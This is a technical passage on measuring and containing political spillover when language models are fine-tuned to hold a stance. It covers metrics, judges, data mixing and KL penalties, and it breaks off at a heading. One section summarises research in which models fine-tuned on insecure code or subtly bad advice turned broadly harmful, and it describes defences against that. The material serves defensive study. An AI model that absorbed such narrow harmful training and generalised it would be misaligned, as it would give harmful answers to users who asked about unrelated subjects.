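Here s̄ is the average lean score over the repeated answers. A category's signed mean shift is the average of Δ(q) over all its questions. On this scale, a negative value means a move to the right.

Zhang and colleagues use a root-mean-square shift, which ignores direction:

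R = √[ (1/(n − 1)) Σ (Sᵢ − Sᵢ⁰)² ]

Sᵢ is the trained model's stance on topic i, Sᵢ⁰ is the original model's, and the sum covers every topic except the target. With the six IDEOINST topics, n − 1 is 5. Their scale runs from −1 (every answer left-leaning) to 1 (every answer right-leaning), so it is twice as long as Graham and colleagues' scale and runs in the opposite direction. On this scale, training Llama-3.1-8B on right-leaning answers about crime gave an R of 0.847. If every off-target topic had shifted right by that amount, about 42 in every 100 answers on those topics would have switched from left to right.

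The two measures can give very different pictures of the same model. The table shows three invented sets of shifts on five off-target topics.

| Off-target shifts | Signed mean | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.45, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2, 0 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

In the first row, the squares add up to 5 × 0.04 = 0.20, so their mean is 0.04 and the root mean square is 0.2. In the second row, the only nonzero square is 0.2025, so the mean is 0.0405 and the root mean square is 0.201. The root mean square is therefore the same to two decimal places for a model that has moved on every issue and one that has moved a long way on a single issue. Their signed means differ, at 0.20 and 0.09. The two models need different remedies, since a developer could correct the second with extra training examples on the one issue that moved.

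In the third row, the signed mean is zero even though four of the five topics moved, because the opposite shifts cancel. Similar cancellation occurred in the GPT-4.1 copy trained on a classical-music snob's opinions, which moved 0.19 to the right on personal relationships and 0.10 to the left on politics outside the West. Across the ten categories, its signed mean is −0.03, while the root mean square of the published shifts is 0.08.

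The root mean square can still miss spillover because Zhang and colleagues average the answers within each topic before squaring, so opposite shifts inside a topic cancel. Squaring also turns random variation into apparent spillover. If the original model answered 100 questions per topic at random, once each, and the answers were scored −1 or 1, two runs would typically differ by about 0.14 per topic. Real answers vary less, but R would still be above zero. A developer can find this baseline by measuring the original model twice and calculating R between the two runs.

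Neither measure shows whose opinions the model has moved towards. OpinionsQA, a set of 1,506 multiple-choice questions that Santurkar and colleagues took from 15 rounds of Pew surveys, allows a comparison with real groups of Americans. Graham and colleagues read the probability that the model gives to each answer letter and compare the result with the answers of a group G:

closeness to G = 1 − (1/N) Σ W(model's answers, G's answers)

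N is the number of questions, and W is the Wasserstein distance that Jo used, rescaled for each question. The closeness to Republicans is then subtracted from the closeness to Democrats.

| GPT-4.1 version | Closeness to Democrats | Closeness to Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.709 | 0.662 | +0.047 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.710 | 0.703 | +0.008 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.701 | 0.628 | +0.072 |
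| Balanced economics | 0.724 | 0.690 | +0.034 |

Left-leaning training moved the model's answers away from both parties, but farther from Republicans, so the last column makes the model look more like a Democrat. The right-trained model came closer to Republicans without moving away from Democrats. A developer who reports only the difference leaves out how the answers moved relative to each party.

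Results also differed widely between topics, which the average over 1,506 questions does not show. The left-trained and right-trained models' difference scores were 0.24 apart on Pew's 2020 gun questions but identical on automation.

### Why the target change belongs beside the spillover

Low spillover alone doesn't show that a method confines the change to the intended issue. A training run with its learning rate set to zero has no spillover because it changes no answers. Methods that merely slow learning also look somewhat better than they should. When Graham and colleagues trained Gemma on left-leaning economics for four passes through the data instead of eight, the average off-target shift fell from 0.087 to 0.073, though nothing about the shorter run was designed to confine the change.

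Reports of spillover should therefore include the change on held-out target questions. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that freezes the neurons shared between topics. They tabulate R for each training topic but show the target change only in diagrams, so readers can't calculate exactly how much the method reduced that change. Their headline reduction of about 20 percent is also easy to misread. For Llama-3.1-8B, it matches an average fall in R of 0.207 points on the stance scale. As a share of the spillover from ordinary fine-tuning, the average fall was about 31 percent.

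One way to summarize spillover is to divide the off-target shift by the target shift. For GPT-4.1, this ratio was about 0.87 after right-leaning training (0.20 divided by 0.23) and 0.73 after left-leaning training (0.19 divided by 0.26). But the ratio becomes erratic when the target shift is small. A fairer way to compare two methods is to save copies of each model at several stages of training and compare their off-target shifts when both have reached the same target shift.

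These comparisons should use the sorted list. The spillover figure should include the questions whose answers must not change. A question whose answer must change counts as a failure if the answer stays the same.

### Judges, forced choices and political questionnaires

All these formulas need a score for each answer, which usually comes from another language model. In Graham and colleagues' main experiments, GPT-4.1 judged copies of itself. A judge with a left-leaning bias may place the centre too far to the left and so rate every answer as more right-wing than it is. If the error is the same before and after training, it cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other. It doesn't cancel if the answers take on an academic tone after training and this affects the judge's scores, or if the judge gives mildly and strongly partisan answers nearly the same score.

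One check is to make the model choose between a left-coded and a right-coded option, without a judge. The table compares these choices with the judge's ratings for six copies of Gemma. Both columns show the change from the original model, and a negative number is a move to the right.

| Training data | Change in judge's score | Change in share of left-coded choices |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | −0.039 | −0.179 |
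| Left-leaning economics | +0.087 | +0.069 |
| Balanced economics | −0.060 | −0.065 |
| Right-coded music | −0.038 | −0.264 |
| Left-coded music | +0.024 | +0.150 |
| Classical-music snobbery | +0.013 | −0.124 |

The columns use different units, so the signs and rankings of the effects are comparable across them, but the sizes aren't directly comparable. The classical-music model moved well to the right in its forced choices, but the judge's scores show no clear shift. Right-coded music had about four times the effect of balanced economics in the forced choices, but a smaller effect than balanced economics in the judge's scores.

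Forced choice makes a model take a side where it would normally decline, so it isn't automatically the better measure. It can also miss what a model writes in an open answer. On Pew's questions about race, the difference scores of GPT-4.1's left-trained and right-trained copies were only 0.01 apart. Yet the judge rated 45 percent of the right-trained copy's answers to an open question about Black people as extreme. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) put matched questions in both formats to seven open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download). The two answers fell on the same side of the issue in only 70.6 percent of cases. Since users mostly ask open questions, a developer should treat open answers as the main measure and use forced choices to check the judge.

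Using several judges also helps. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues took the median score of three judges, which were not told which model had written an answer or which version of the question had been asked. Pairs of judges agreed on whether an answer was for, against or neutral in 70 to 78 percent of cases for open-weight models, and in 40 to 58 percent for closed models, which are available only through their makers. The choice of judge hardly changed the average effects, but it did change the number of answers that switched sides. Members of the research team also scored 200 of the open-weight models' answers and agreed with the median on the side taken in 80.5 percent of cases.

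A judge also needs a neutral option. Zhang and colleagues gave their judge only two labels, "left leaning" and "right leaning", and their prompt for generating answers also called for a leaning. This setup can't detect when a model has stopped taking sides, as Llama-2-7B partly did on guns and science in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

The best-known published questionnaire, the Political Compass, is a poor way around these choices, though Chen and colleagues used it. It gives only an economic score and a social score, and its makers keep the formula secret. Two scores can't show which issue moved, so Zhang and colleagues left the test out of their spillover calculation. The scores are also unstable. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, describe work by Röttger and colleagues, who found that models' answers flip when the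 models have to use the test's multiple-choice format, and change again with slight rewording.

In their own study, Kamal and colleagues used analysis of variance to find which conditions change the scores. This differs from factor analysis in the statistical sense, which looks for hidden dimensions behind the answers. They fine-tuned four small models on eight data sets, half of them political, and collected 2,693 test results using ten prompts. The prompt and the fine-tuning often changed the scores, while sampling settings such as temperature made almost no difference. The political content of the training data didn't seem to matter. Non-political data significantly changed the social score in 15 of 16 comparisons with the original models, and political data did so in 13. Each kind of data significantly changed the economic score in 11 of 16 comparisons.

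These counts don't measure how large the shifts were or whether they had a consistent direction, so political data may still have moved the scores further or more consistently. But a change in a model's Political Compass score after stance training is weak evidence of political spillover unless a copy trained on non-political data keeps its original score.

### How much the answers vary with wording

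Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also measured how much a model's stance depends on the questioner's word choice. They wrote pairs of questions that described the same policy proposal in different contested terms. In one pair, the first question asked about British military aid to "the Ukrainian government" in response to "Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the second asked about aid to "the Kiev regime" in response to "Russia's special military operation". The questions covered ten topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, and the team ran each question five times on ten models.

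Changing the wording reversed the side a model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2 percent for the three closed ones. A pair counted as a reversal only if its answers fell on opposite sides of the neutral midpoint.

| Models | Multiple choice | Open answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Three closed | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

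Most of the closed models' multiple-choice figure comes from GPT-6 Luna, which reversed in 20.9 percent of pairs. Neither of the others reversed in more than 0.9 percent. The 9.8 percent for open answers depends on the judge, and ranges from 7.8 to 20.5 percent when each judge scores alone. The paired terms aren't exact synonyms. Calling the war "unprovoked" is a claim about who started it, so some reversals may be reasonable responses to a different question.

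For the open-weight models, the average gap between the two wordings was 0.88 points on a five-point scale, or 22 percent of the scale's length. Right-leaning economics training moved GPT-4.1's off-target answers by about 20 percent of the length of a different scale. The comparison is rough because the models and scales differ, but changing the vocabulary can evidently move an answer as much as spillover does.

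A developer should therefore measure how often the original model switches sides when a question is reworded, and use that rate as a baseline. If 10 percent of off-target answers switch after training, but 17 percent of the original model's answers switch with rewording, the switches after training are poor evidence of spillover on their own. Asking both versions of the model the same questions removes some, but not all, of this variation. In two of the four models that Kamal and colleagues tested, Gemma and Mistral, the effect of fine-tuning depended on the prompt, so the developer should ask each contested question in both sides' vocabulary, before and after training. A shift in the same direction under both wordings can be real even if it is smaller than the effect of the wording.

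The test questions should also reveal nothing about the person asking. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues added a short biography to neutral survey questions, models' answers to self-described liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model.

### Showing that an answer has stayed where it was

A shift that isn't statistically significant may still be large. A significance test checks whether the data rule out a shift of exactly zero, and a small or noisy test rules out very little. A developer could make almost any spillover non-significant by asking the model fewer questions.

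When Graham and colleagues mixed non-political examples into the right-leaning economics data, the remaining shift was significant in only two of the ten off-target categories. In one of the other eight, politics outside the West, the estimated shift was −0.05, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.00. That result is compatible with no shift and with a shift about half the size of the average spillover from unmixed training.

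An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the shift is too large, and makes the developer disprove it. The developer first sets a margin m, the largest shift that would be acceptable. Two one-sided tests follow:

- Is the shift greater than −m?
- Is the shift less than +m?

If the data support both that the shift is greater than −m and that it is less than +m, each at the 5 percent level, the developer can conclude that the shift lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval falls between −m and +m.

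With a margin of 0.05 and the published 95 percent intervals, which make the test slightly stricter, five of the eight non-significant categories pass. Politics outside the West, history before 1900 and education do not, so the data don't establish whether the model moved or stayed still on those three. A shift can also be statistically significant but well within the margin. For example, balanced economics training moved GPT-4.1's cultural taste by −0.02, with an interval from −0.03 to −0.01.

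The developer has to set the margin before seeing the results, because afterward anyone could choose one wide enough to pass. The margin should reflect how much change would matter to the people using the model. If the measurements are noisy, the developer should ask the model more questions rather than widen the margin.

The number of questions can be estimated beforehand. The published interval for Gemma's right-leaning economics training implies that shifts on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 0.18. For a margin of 0.05 and an 80 percent chance that a model with no true shift passes, the number of questions needed is roughly

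n = ((1.64 + 1.28) × 0.18 / 0.05)² ≈ 110

The 1.64 comes from testing at the 5 percent level and the 1.28 from the 80 percent chance of passing. The result is 110 questions per category. If ten categories all have to pass and their results are independent, a model whose change is perfectly confined to the target issue would pass all ten only about 11 percent of the time, because 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11. Raising the chance for each category to 98 percent raises the overall chance to about 82 percent and requires roughly 200 questions per category.

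## Choosing the training examples

All developers control the training file, even those who fine-tune a closed model through a company's paid service without access to its weights. They have to decide how to write the stance examples, what other examples to mix in, and how many of them to use.

### Writing the stance examples

The question in a stance example, as well as the answer, can contain opinions on other issues. Zhang and colleagues print a sample from the IDEOINST data on crime and guns that includes a question about whether the criminal justice system treats Black people less fairly than white people. The left-leaning answer blames systemic bias, and the right-leaning one warns against generalising. Either answer trains the model on race directly. A developer should check every question and answer against the list of answers that must not change, and rewrite or drop any example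 that overlaps with it.

Researchers usually have a language model write the answers, so its instructions matter too. Graham and colleagues generated their right-leaning economics answers with a prompt describing an economist whose framework emphasises market efficiency. Zhang and colleagues ask for "the principles and values typically associated with" a leaning in the template they print for IDEOINST questions. Instructions like these produce the answers of a type of thinker, but a single-issue stance needs only a position and its reasons. A narrower instruction would state the position, list the permitted reasons and mention no ideology. If the persona explanation is right, answers written that way should cause less spillover, but neither team tested this.

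The evidence on tone is more direct. Graham and colleagues rewrote the right-leaning answers in a chatbot's tone, which reduced the average shift on untargeted issues by about a third. The shift on criminal justice shrank from −0.32 to −0.11, but the shifts on the environment and education hardly changed. The share of extreme answers to open questions about social groups fell from 28 to 2 percent.

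The two tests that don't use a judge show little or no benefit:

| Measure | Right, academic | Right, chatbot | Left, academic | Left, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift in judge's score, ten categories | −0.20 | −0.13 | +0.19 | +0.16 |
| Left-coded forced choices | 23% | 27% | 84% | 83% |
| Shift towards Democrats over Republicans, Pew questions | −0.039 | −0.049 | +0.025 | +0.026 |

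On the Pew questions, the chatbot version of the right-leaning answers moved the model slightly further right than the academic version did, so the chatbot tone may have changed how openly the model voices its new leaning more than the leaning itself. Graham and colleagues don't report how far the chatbot-toned models moved on the held-out economics questions, so those models may have learned the target stance less well. The plain tone is still worth using because most users read open answers and it takes no extra work.

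### Why balanced answers may not be neutral

Even-handed training answers about economics can still shift a model's politics on other issues. When Graham and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4.1 on balanced answers, it moved right in all ten off-target categories, by 0.05 on average. Most of the drift seems to come from the answers' academic tone, since a chatbot version of them moved the model by less than 0.02, and balanced answers to practical business questions moved it by less than 0.01.

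Graham and colleagues conclude that balanced economics has right-coded implications relative to the original model. Another reading is that the original model leaned slightly left and the balanced answers taught it to take middle positions. Its score on held-out economics questions went from 0.54 to 0.50, the midpoint of the scale. Gemma also drifted to near the midpoint, ending at 0.52. On either reading, the answers moved away from the original model's.

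The balanced copy also produced extreme content more readily than the original model. Graham and colleagues gave each model 85 prompts designed to elicit extreme right-wing views, many of them leading, and scored the answers from 0 (extreme) to 1 (safe). The original model scored 0.86, the balanced copy 0.71 and the right-trained copy 0.60. Before using a supposedly neutral set, a developer should train a copy of the model on that set alone and measure how much its answers shift.

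### What each kind of added data teaches

Suppose the developer wants to train a model to oppose a higher minimum wage without changing its answers on gun laws. Three kinds of example might help.

| Added data | Example | What the model learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral data | How to rename a file in Python | To keep its usual voice on everyday questions |
| Counter-stance data | A written answer in favour of stricter gun laws | That opposing a higher minimum wage can go with a left-leaning view on guns |
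| The original model's own answers | Several answers on gun laws, sampled before training | To keep giving the same mix of answers, including hedges and refusals |

An added example raises the loss only if training has made its answer less likely. A model can shift from left to right on gun laws without changing its answer to a Python question, so neutral data counteracts that shift only indirectly. Such data helps if the shift comes with a change of voice or persona that would also show in the Python answer. The other two kinds of data include answers about guns, so they counteract the shift directly.

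They differ in how they pull on the weights. Let p₀ be the original model's distribution over answers to a question x, and p the distribution of the model in training. If each answer y comes from p₀, the average loss is

E[−log p(y | x)] = H(p₀) + KL(p₀ ‖ p)

The first term, H(p₀), is the entropy of the original answers and stays constant throughout training. The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. At the start of training p equals p₀, so on average these examples don't pull the weights in any direction until the model drifts. An answer that a person or another model wrote pulls the model from the first step towards the writer's wording as well as the opinion. The formula holds only for an average over many samples. With a single sampled answer per question, the model can memorise that answer and lose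 the variety of the original ones.

### Mixing economics with generic answers

Graham and colleagues ran the most direct test of adding neutral data to political training. They combined their 200 right-leaning economics answers with 200 generic ones about programming, productivity and practical tasks, shuffled the set and trained GPT-4.1 on it with the same settings as before. They did the same with the left-leaning answers. The model still trained on each economics answer four times, so any reduction in spillover came from the generic examples and not from less training on economics.

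| Off-target category | Right | Right, mixed | Left | Left, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | 0.00 | +0.20 | +0.14 |
| Politics outside the West | −0.23 | −0.05 | +0.20 | +0.11 |
| Environment | −0.25 | −0.10 | +0.17 | +0.14 |
| Science and technology | −0.18 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.11 |
| Moral foundations | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.06 |
| History before 1900 | −0.20 | −0.02 | +0.23 | +0.10 |
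| Health and medicine | −0.17 | −0.01 | +0.23 | +0.10 |
| Education | −0.21 | −0.03 | +0.19 | +0.11 |
| Personal relationships | −0.19 | +0.01 | +0.15 | +0.07 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.01 | +0.20 | +0.04 |

The right-trained model's average shift shrank to −0.02, and only its shifts on the environment and science remained significant. The left-trained model's spillover fell by about half, from +0.20 without mixing to +0.10, but remained significant in all ten categories. It kept most of its shift on the environment and lost most of its shift on cultural taste. This difference is roughly what one would expect if generic answers preserve the model's everyday voice better than its politics, though each mixed model comes from a single training run.

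Graham and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sides to the original GPT-4.1 already leaning left. Right-leaning training works against that leaning, so it loses more of its effect when other data dilutes it.

Another possible explanation is that mixing cut the partisan effect by roughly 70 percent on both sides, while the generic answers moved both models slightly left. The two mixed models are at −0.02 and +0.10, each 0.06 from their midpoint of +0.04. Without mixing, the midpoint was about zero and each model was about 0.20 from it. Training a copy on the 200 generic answers alone would show which explanation is right, but none of the 22 fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 that the paper lists was trained that way.

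The team also cites the extreme-content prompts as evidence of the asymmetry. Mixing raised the right-trained model's safety score from 0.60 to 0.78, most of the way back to the original model's 0.86, while the left-trained model's score barely changed, from 0.88 to 0.89. But these prompts were about right-wing views, and the left-trained model was already as safe on them as the original model, so there was no lost safety for mixing to restore.

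The larger gap in this experiment is that Graham and colleagues publish scores on 25 held-out economics questions, the target issue, for the unmixed models and several prompted versions, but not for the mixed models. Mixing could have weakened the economics stance as much as it weakened the spillover, so the experiment doesn't show that mixing confines the change to economics.

Earlier results suggest that a stance can survive much heavier dilution. Chen and colleagues mixed 1,000 IDEOINST answers on gender and sexuality with 10,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, and then with all 52,000. They found that training could substantially shift the model's bias even when only about one example in fifty was political. They included a model trained on Alpaca alone for comparison, and they warn that Alpaca may contain some ideological content. Their examples were openly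 political and five times as numerous as Graham and colleagues', so the two experiments don't contradict each other. Together, they suggest that the ratio of neutral to political examples is a poor guide to how much of the political effect will remain.

### Ordinary answers mixed into harmful training data

Researchers have tested mixing more thoroughly against emergent misalignment than against political spillover. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 on insecure code and on subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. Each run used 5,400 examples of one kind. They compared mixing with several alternatives, including a KL penalty for departing from the original model and inoculation prompting, in which a system prompt during training instructs the model to misbehave.

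Their tests measure the two things a developer needs to know. Held-out questions from the training subject show whether the model learned the narrow behaviour, which corresponds to the target stance. Open-ended questions on unrelated subjects show how far the harm spread, which corresponds to spillover. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was harmful and whether it was coherent.

In the simplest version, which they call interleaving, the team took random answers to harmless requests from WildGuardMix, a public data set, and spread them evenly through the training file. A 5 percent dose, about 270 added answers, cut the 7B model's rate of harmful answers to unrelated questions from 18.8 to 2.2 percent, averaged over the four subjects. The rate within the training subject stayed at about 36 percent.

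Larger doses made the answers less coherent. The share of incoherent answers to unrelated questions was 18 percent with no added data, about the same at the 5 percent dose, and almost 30 percent at the 20 percent dose. The added answers came from other models, and Kaczér and colleagues suspected that their mismatch with the original model was the problem. So they had the original model answer the same kinds of request and mixed in those answers instead. Incoherence then stayed below 15 percent at every dose. At 5 percent, these answers reduced the spread of harm about as well as the random ones had.

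The advantage was clearer in the 32B model. At the 5 percent dose, both versions cut harmful answers to unrelated questions from about 30 to about 5 percent, though the model trained with its own answers was incoherent only 1.8 percent of the time, versus 7.4 percent for the one trained with other models' answers. This is the best available evidence for replaying the original model's answers. But the prompts were general requests, and nobody in this study tried replaying answers about politics.

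Generic data may work less well against political spillover than against broad maliciousness. A broadly malicious model would answer a question about cooking or travel differently from a helpful one, so an ordinary answer is evidence against the malicious persona. But conservatives and progressives would give much the same instructions for renaming a file, so those instructions don't distinguish one political persona from the other. This could explain why 270 ordinary answers nearly stopped the harm from spreading in Qwen, while 200 generic answers removed only half of the spillover in the left-trained GPT-4.1, though the models and training sets differ in many other ways. For comparable protection, a developer probably needs to add examples whose questions left-leaning and right-leaning writers would answer differently.

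### Selecting examples by the gap in loss

Kaczér and colleagues devised a way to find the most useful examples automatically, adapting a method that Moore and Lewis published in 2010 for choosing training text. They first trained several models to be broadly harmful. Each candidate example d then received the score

s(d) = (L̄ₘ(d) − L₀(d)) / (L₀(d) + ε)

L₀(d) is the aligned model's average loss per word fragment on the answer, and L̄ₘ(d) is the same quantity averaged over the harmful models. A high score means that the aligned model gives the answer a much higher probability than the harmful models do, so training on that answer should counteract a move towards them. None of the harmful models had been trained on the data set under test, so the method had to work on a new kind of harm.

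The constant ε keeps very predictable answers from dominating the ranking. Suppose the aligned model's loss is 0.80 on one answer and the harmful models' loss is 1.20, while on a short, formulaic answer the losses are 0.02 and 0.06. Without ε, the scores are 0.5 and 2, so the short answer ranks higher even though its losses differ by only 0.04. With ε at 0.1, the scores are about 0.44 and 0.33, and the order reverses.

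Many of the top-ranked examples were refusals, because aligned models refuse harmful requests and misaligned ones often comply. Training on these refusals made answers to general questions less coherent, so the team removed answers with words such as "sorry" or "cannot" in their first ten words. The table gives results for the 7B model, averaged over the four training subjects. Each cell shows the percentage of harmful answers to unrelated questions, followed by the percentage of incoherent ones.

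| Added data | Random answers | Selected answers, refusals removed | Original model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 / 18.1 | 18.8 / 18.1 | 18.8 / 18.1 |
| 1% | 10.1 / 12.1 | 9.6 / 11.9 | 10.7 / 10.2 |
| 5% | 2.2 / 18.5 | 1.0 / 13.4 | 2.4 / 12.9 |
| 20% | 1.2 / 29.6 | 0.5 / 12.8 | 1.9 / 14.5 |
| 50% | 0.4 / 26.4 | 0.2 / 13.4 | 0.5 / 13.3 |

Selected data kept incoherence low at every dose and reduced harmful answers slightly more than random data did. About 13 percent of answers were still incoherent, compared with 1 percent for the untrained model, so the narrow training had caused damage that no mixture repaired.

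The case for selection is weaker on the 32B model. At the 5 percent dose, selected answers did better than random ones for code and medical advice but worse for legal and security advice. Without the refusal filter, selection left 11 percent of answers harmful, about twice as many as random data. At the 50 percent dose, selection did better, with 0.3 percent of answers harmful compared with 1.0 percent for random data. All these figures come from single training runs, so the small differences may be noise.

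The method adds little computing time for anyone who trains many models. In Kaczér and colleagues' example, scoring 10,000 candidates with three harmful models and one aligned model takes about 0.7 hours on one GPU, while 100 fine-tuning runs take about 80 hours.

### A political version of the selection method

The same idea could help to confine a political stance, with left-trained and right-trained models in place of the harmful ones. This adaptation is untested. Suitable models already exist in research, such as the left-trained and right-trained copies that Zhang and colleagues used to locate political neurons. For a model that is to move right on the minimum wage, the steps would be:

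1. Train left and right copies of the original model on several issues other than the target.
2. Sample the original model's answers to questions from the "must not move" list.
3. Calculate each answer's average loss under the original model, the left copies and the right copies.
4. Calculate one gap for the right copies and another for the left copies, using the formula above.
5. Rank the answers by the smaller of their two gaps and mix in those at the top.

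A simpler score would be the right copies' loss minus the left copies' loss, but it would choose the most strongly left-leaning answers. Training on those could push the model's views on guns or abortion to the left of where they began. Ranking by the smaller gap favours answers that are typical of the original model but not of the left or right copies.

Refusals would probably cause trouble here too. A partisan copy has learned to take sides, so an answer in which the original model declines to give an opinion would score highly. If too much of the added data consists of these answers, the model may start declining on subjects where it used to answer. The developer should include refusals about as often as the original model produces them.

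Style can also skew the scores, because both partisan copies may assign a low probability to the original model's answers if their own training answers were shorter or drier, whatever their politics. Scoring the same answers with a copy trained on balanced answers, written in the same style as the partisan ones, would show how much of the gap comes from style. All of this requires the probability that each model assigns to a given answer, which developers can get from open-weight models but often can't from closed ones.

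### Counter-stance data

Counter-stance data combines positions that no standard persona holds, so it targets the association between issues most directly. A limited search found no published test of such data on political issues. Graham and colleagues tested only generic mixing, and Zhang and colleagues compared their own method with ordinary fine-tuning and with freezing random neurons. The case for counter-stance data therefore rests on reasoning about how training works.

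A toy calculation shows what it might achieve. Suppose training can change a model in two ways: by a shared shift s, which moves every issue equally, and by separate shifts on single issues. The target has to move by d, so its separate shift is d − s. Suppose also that training finds the cheapest combination, where the cost is

c·s² + (d − s)²

and c says how hard the shared shift is to make. The cost is lowest at s = d / (1 + c). In GPT-4.1, off-target issues moved about 80 percent as far as economics did, which corresponds to c = 0.25.

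Now add examples that hold k other issues where they were. Each of those issues needs a separate shift of −s to cancel the shared one, which adds k·s² to the cost. The lowest point becomes

s = d / (1 + c + k)

Protecting one issue reduces spillover on all the unprotected issues from 80 to 44 percent of the target shift. Protecting four reduces it to 19 percent, and protecting nine reduces it to 10 percent. The target still moves by the full d. In this model, examples on a few issues also protect issues that have no examples, and the first few protected issues help most.

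Real models probably have several shared components, such as one for economic questions, one for social questions and one for tone. Examples about guns and immigration would do little to keep a component that mainly affects energy and the environment from changing. The protected issues should therefore cover different areas of politics, including some close to the target issue.

The calculation also shows why examples on other issues should match the model's original leaning and not exaggerate it in the direction opposite to the target's shift. If the added examples push each of the k issues away from the target's new direction by an amount e, the shared shift becomes (d − k·e) / (1 + c + k). With a target shift of 0.25 to the right and four issues pushed 0.1 to the left, the shared shift is about −0.03, so issues that appear nowhere in the training data would drift slightly left. If the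 original model has mixed or moderate views, the examples should too, and the easiest way to get them is to sample the model's own answers. Written counter-stance answers are more useful where the original model usually declines to answer or gives the same vague reply on every issue, because such replies do little to contradict a persona.

Both kinds of example must match the sorted list. In the sick-pay case, replaying the original answer that sick pay doesn't reduce employment would train the model to contradict its new claim about labour costs. Answers that must change need examples of the new answer. Answers that may change are best left out, so that training neither requires nor prevents a change.

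### How much to add

The amounts of added training data in published studies are hard to compare because each team measures them relative to a different base. Kaczér and colleagues' 5 percent and Graham and colleagues' 100 percent both come to between 200 and 270 added examples, while Chen and colleagues added 10,000 and 52,000. No political study has varied the number of added examples and reported, for each number, how far the model's stance moved on both the target issue and the others.

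A developer with 200 stance examples could train separate copies of the model with 0, 50, 200 and 800 protective examples on other issues, keeping the stance examples and the number of passes through them constant. The developer should spread the protective examples through the training file, as both Kaczér and colleagues and Graham and colleagues did, and compare the copies when their stance on the target issue has shifted by the same amount. The developer should also keep some off-target issues out of the training file. If the protective examples cover gun laws, immigration and energy, a good score on new questions about those issues shows only that the model learned to treat the three as exceptions. Its stance on abortion or policing could still have shifted, and a test that resembles the training data would miss it.

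## Limiting how far and where the weights move

A developer who runs the training program can directly restrict how the model changes, regardless of the training examples. They can add a penalty to the loss when the model's answers or internal activity differ from the original model's. They can also freeze some weights, or train fewer weights for less time. A customer who only uploads examples to a company's fine-tuning service can use these options only if the company offers them. Zhang and colleagues tested freezing on political stances, but the evidence on the other restrictions comes mainly from work on emergent misalignment and on harmless tasks such as arithmetic.

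### How a KL penalty works

A KL penalty adds a second term to the training loss:

L = cross-entropy + λ · KL(trained ‖ original)

Cross-entropy is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and the second term compares the trained model's probabilities with the original model's. The developer sets λ (lambda) to make departures cheap or expensive. At each step the program does the following:

1. It runs some text through the model in training and records the probability of every possible next fragment.
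2. It runs the same text through the original model.
3. It calculates the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities.
4. It multiplies the divergence by λ, adds the cross-entropy and adjusts the weights to lower the total.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small added set, called an adapter. As Kaczér and colleagues point out, the program can switch the adapter off to recover the original model, so the extra run needs hardly any more memory.

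The effect of the penalty depends on which questions the text contains. For a question with two possible answers, let p₀ be the original model's probability of supporting a policy and p the trained model's. Then

KL = p · ln(p / p₀) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p) / (1 − p₀))

Suppose the developer wants to raise support on the target question from 20 to 80 percent. That change produces a divergence of 0.8 × ln 4 + 0.2 × ln 0.25, or about 0.83 nats (the unit for divergences calculated with natural logarithms). A drift from 50 to 60 percent on an off-target question produces a divergence of only about 0.02 nats.

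A penalty on target questions therefore works against the intended change. With λ at 1, the total loss on this question is −ln p plus the divergence, which is lowest when p is about 0.58. Longer training won't raise p to 0.8, because above 0.58 the penalty rises faster than the cross-entropy falls.

A penalty on off-target questions avoids that conflict, but a weak one lets many answers drift a little. For small changes the cost grows with the square of the drift:

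KL ≈ (p − p₀)² / (2 · p₀ · (1 − p₀))

Moving one answer from 50 to 90 percent gives a KL divergence of 0.37 nats from the original model, while moving four answers from 50 to 60 percent gives a total of only 0.08. Political spillover often resembles the second case, with a moderate shift on nearly everything.

If the program averages the divergence over the questions, a drift of ten points on every off-target question adds only 0.002 to the loss when λ is 0.1. Raising support on the target question from 80 to 80.2 percent lowers the cross-entropy by 0.0025, so the total loss still falls if that small gain comes with a ten-point drift on every other question. When λ is 10, the same drift adds 0.2, and support on the target question would have to rise from 80 to about 98 percent to offset it.

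A developer can use a λ that high if the penalty covers only questions from the "must not move" list. Like the set of replayed answers, the penalty should exclude questions whose answers must or may change with the new stance.

Replaying the original model's own answers has nearly the same purpose as the KL penalty, because it in effect penalises KL(original ‖ trained). The KL penalty uses the reverse, KL(trained ‖ original), and gives a less noisy signal because it compares full sets of probabilities instead of single sampled answers. Suppose the original model gives an extreme answer 1 percent of the time and the trained model gives it 20 percent of the time. KL(trained ‖ original) is then 0.43 nats, and KL(original ‖ trained) is 0.18. If a hedged answer instead falls from 20 to 1 percent, the two figures swap. Replay is therefore better than the penalty at preserving the original hedges,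 but worse at preventing new extreme answers.

Neither divergence measures stance directly. In a long written answer, most of the divergence may come from changes in wording that don't affect the opinion. Calculating it only over the letters of a multiple-choice question avoids this, but then nothing restrains what the model writes in open answers, so it makes sense to include both formats. The developer still has to measure the stance afterwards, because a drift from 50 to 55 percent adds only 0.005 nats, and a small average divergence can hide it.

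### Penalties tested against emergent misalignment

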